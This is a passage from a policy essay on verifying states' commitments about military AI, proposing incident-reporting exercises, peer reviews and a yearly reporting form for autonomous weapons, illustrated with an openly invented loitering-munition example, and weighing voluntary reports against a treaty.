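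States could practise reporting incidents before committing to do so. UNIDIR's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* (2026) includes lessons from a tabletop exercise on buying military AI, using it and responding to incidents. In a similar exercise, each delegation could receive the same ten invented mishaps and decide which it would report. If one delegation reported nine and another two, they would need a tighter definition of "incident" before they could usefully compare yearly totals.

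In a peer review, officials from a few other states examine how a government carries out its commitments and comment on what they find. Parties to the Biological Weapons Convention have tried this voluntarily since 2013, when France invited foreign experts to look at its system. For autonomous weapons, visiting officers could attend a training course, watch a trial of the stop command and ask the lawyers how they decide whether an update needs a new review. The host chooses what to show, so a favourable report proves little. But specialists often notice when an answer doesn't make sense, and the host's staff have to prepare explanations they may never have been asked for before.

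### A first reporting form

A yearly form would make these exchanges comparable. The A Coruña document already calls for most of the records states would need to fill it in. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' *Informal Exchanges on Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), the agenda for the June talks, also contains good questions, such as how states assess legal compliance throughout a system's operational life, but they are open-ended enough for states to answer in generalities. That would be harder if the form required figures, which readers could also compare with the previous year's.

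Below is how a state might answer a short form for one type of loitering munition. All the answers are invented.

| Question | 2027 | 2028 | What other governments could ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| How many munitions may one operator supervise? | 2 | 10 | What allows one person to supervise five times as many? |
| How long and over what area may a munition search under one authorisation? | 20 minutes, 10 square kilometres | 40 minutes, 10 square kilometres | Did lawyers assess the longer search? |
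| How many changes affected targeting, and how many got a new legal review? | 6 changes, 5 reviewed | 14 changes, 3 reviewed | Who decided that 11 changes needed no review? |
| How many planted false targets did operators catch in exercises? | 180 of 200 | 160 of 200 | Did the training or the workload change? |
| What was the slowest response to a stop command in trials? | 2 seconds | No trial held | Why not, and when is the next one? |
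| How many incidents and near misses did units record? | 4 | 0 | Did the incidents stop, or only the reports? |
| What share of attacks has a complete record? | 97% | 85% | Which records are missing? |
| Who outside the chain of command checked these answers? | The ministry's inspector general | Nobody | Why did the check end? |

Together, the 2028 answers would give other governments good reason to ask for an explanation, even though none of them proves a violation. A better interface might justify some increase in munitions per operator.

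Armed forces will not want to publish some of this information, especially the search times. The form could let them choose a range, such as "3 to 10 munitions per operator", although this would hide any change within the range. A state could also deposit a hash of the exact figure and disclose the figure later. The hash would include a random number to prevent guessing, as with the short parts of a sealed attack record.

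The form should distinguish "not applicable" from "not disclosed", and require states to enter every figure again each year instead of ticking a box for "no change". It also seems worth including an open question, adapted from the June agenda, about what would lead the state to withdraw the weapon from service. If a government answers in advance, for example by naming an error rate, others can hold it to a standard it chose itself.

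The 45 states that endorsed the A Coruña document could begin without a vote by agreeing to fill in the form. The officials whom the document encourages them to appoint could complete it. The General Assembly could later invite all its members to join.

### Whether to start with voluntary reports

The clearest advantage of voluntary declarations is speed. The American declaration had 54 endorsers and three working groups 13 months after its launch, while the GGE needed nine years to agree on a non-binding text. A voluntary reporting form is also easier to correct. If half the states misunderstand a question, officials can rewrite it before the next year, whereas a mistake in a treaty may last for decades.

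The United States and China both endorsed the first summit's document in 2023, but neither endorsed the latest one, which weakens the argument that voluntary measures attract the military powers. Løvold reports that the United States and Russia prefer voluntary guidelines to a treaty, but neither has promised to report under them. Horowitz and Kahn think middle powers should carry on anyway and take over some of the practical help that the American process offered to less experienced armed forces. This makes sense for monitoring too, because Türkiye, Ukraine and South Korea have enough relevant weapons to test whether the questions work.

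The main objection is that nobody checks the answers. A state could invent every figure in the table, and an honest state might look worse than a dishonest one, since reporting four near misses attracts more questions than reporting none. Readers should therefore treat the first few years' figures mainly as a baseline for each state, not as a way to rank countries. A check by an inspector general would help, though that official still works for the government.

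States may also use endorsement as a substitute for compliance. After a strike on a bus, a government can point to its endorsement of three documents, and most listeners will not know that the documents require no evidence. Researchers could test this with little effort by asking the 54 states that endorsed the American declaration for the "appropriate information" they promised to release, and publishing the replies. States that had released nothing would at least have to explain what their endorsement meant.

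Opponents of a treaty may also present voluntary reports as a reason not to negotiate one. The history of the arms register suggests that voluntary reporting need not prevent a treaty. In 2013 the Assembly adopted the Arms Trade Treaty by 154 votes to 3, after Iran, North Korea and Syria had blocked consensus at the negotiating conference. The treaty requires its parties to report arms transfers every year and lets them submit the same information they give the register. By then, however, states had been reporting voluntarily for two decades.
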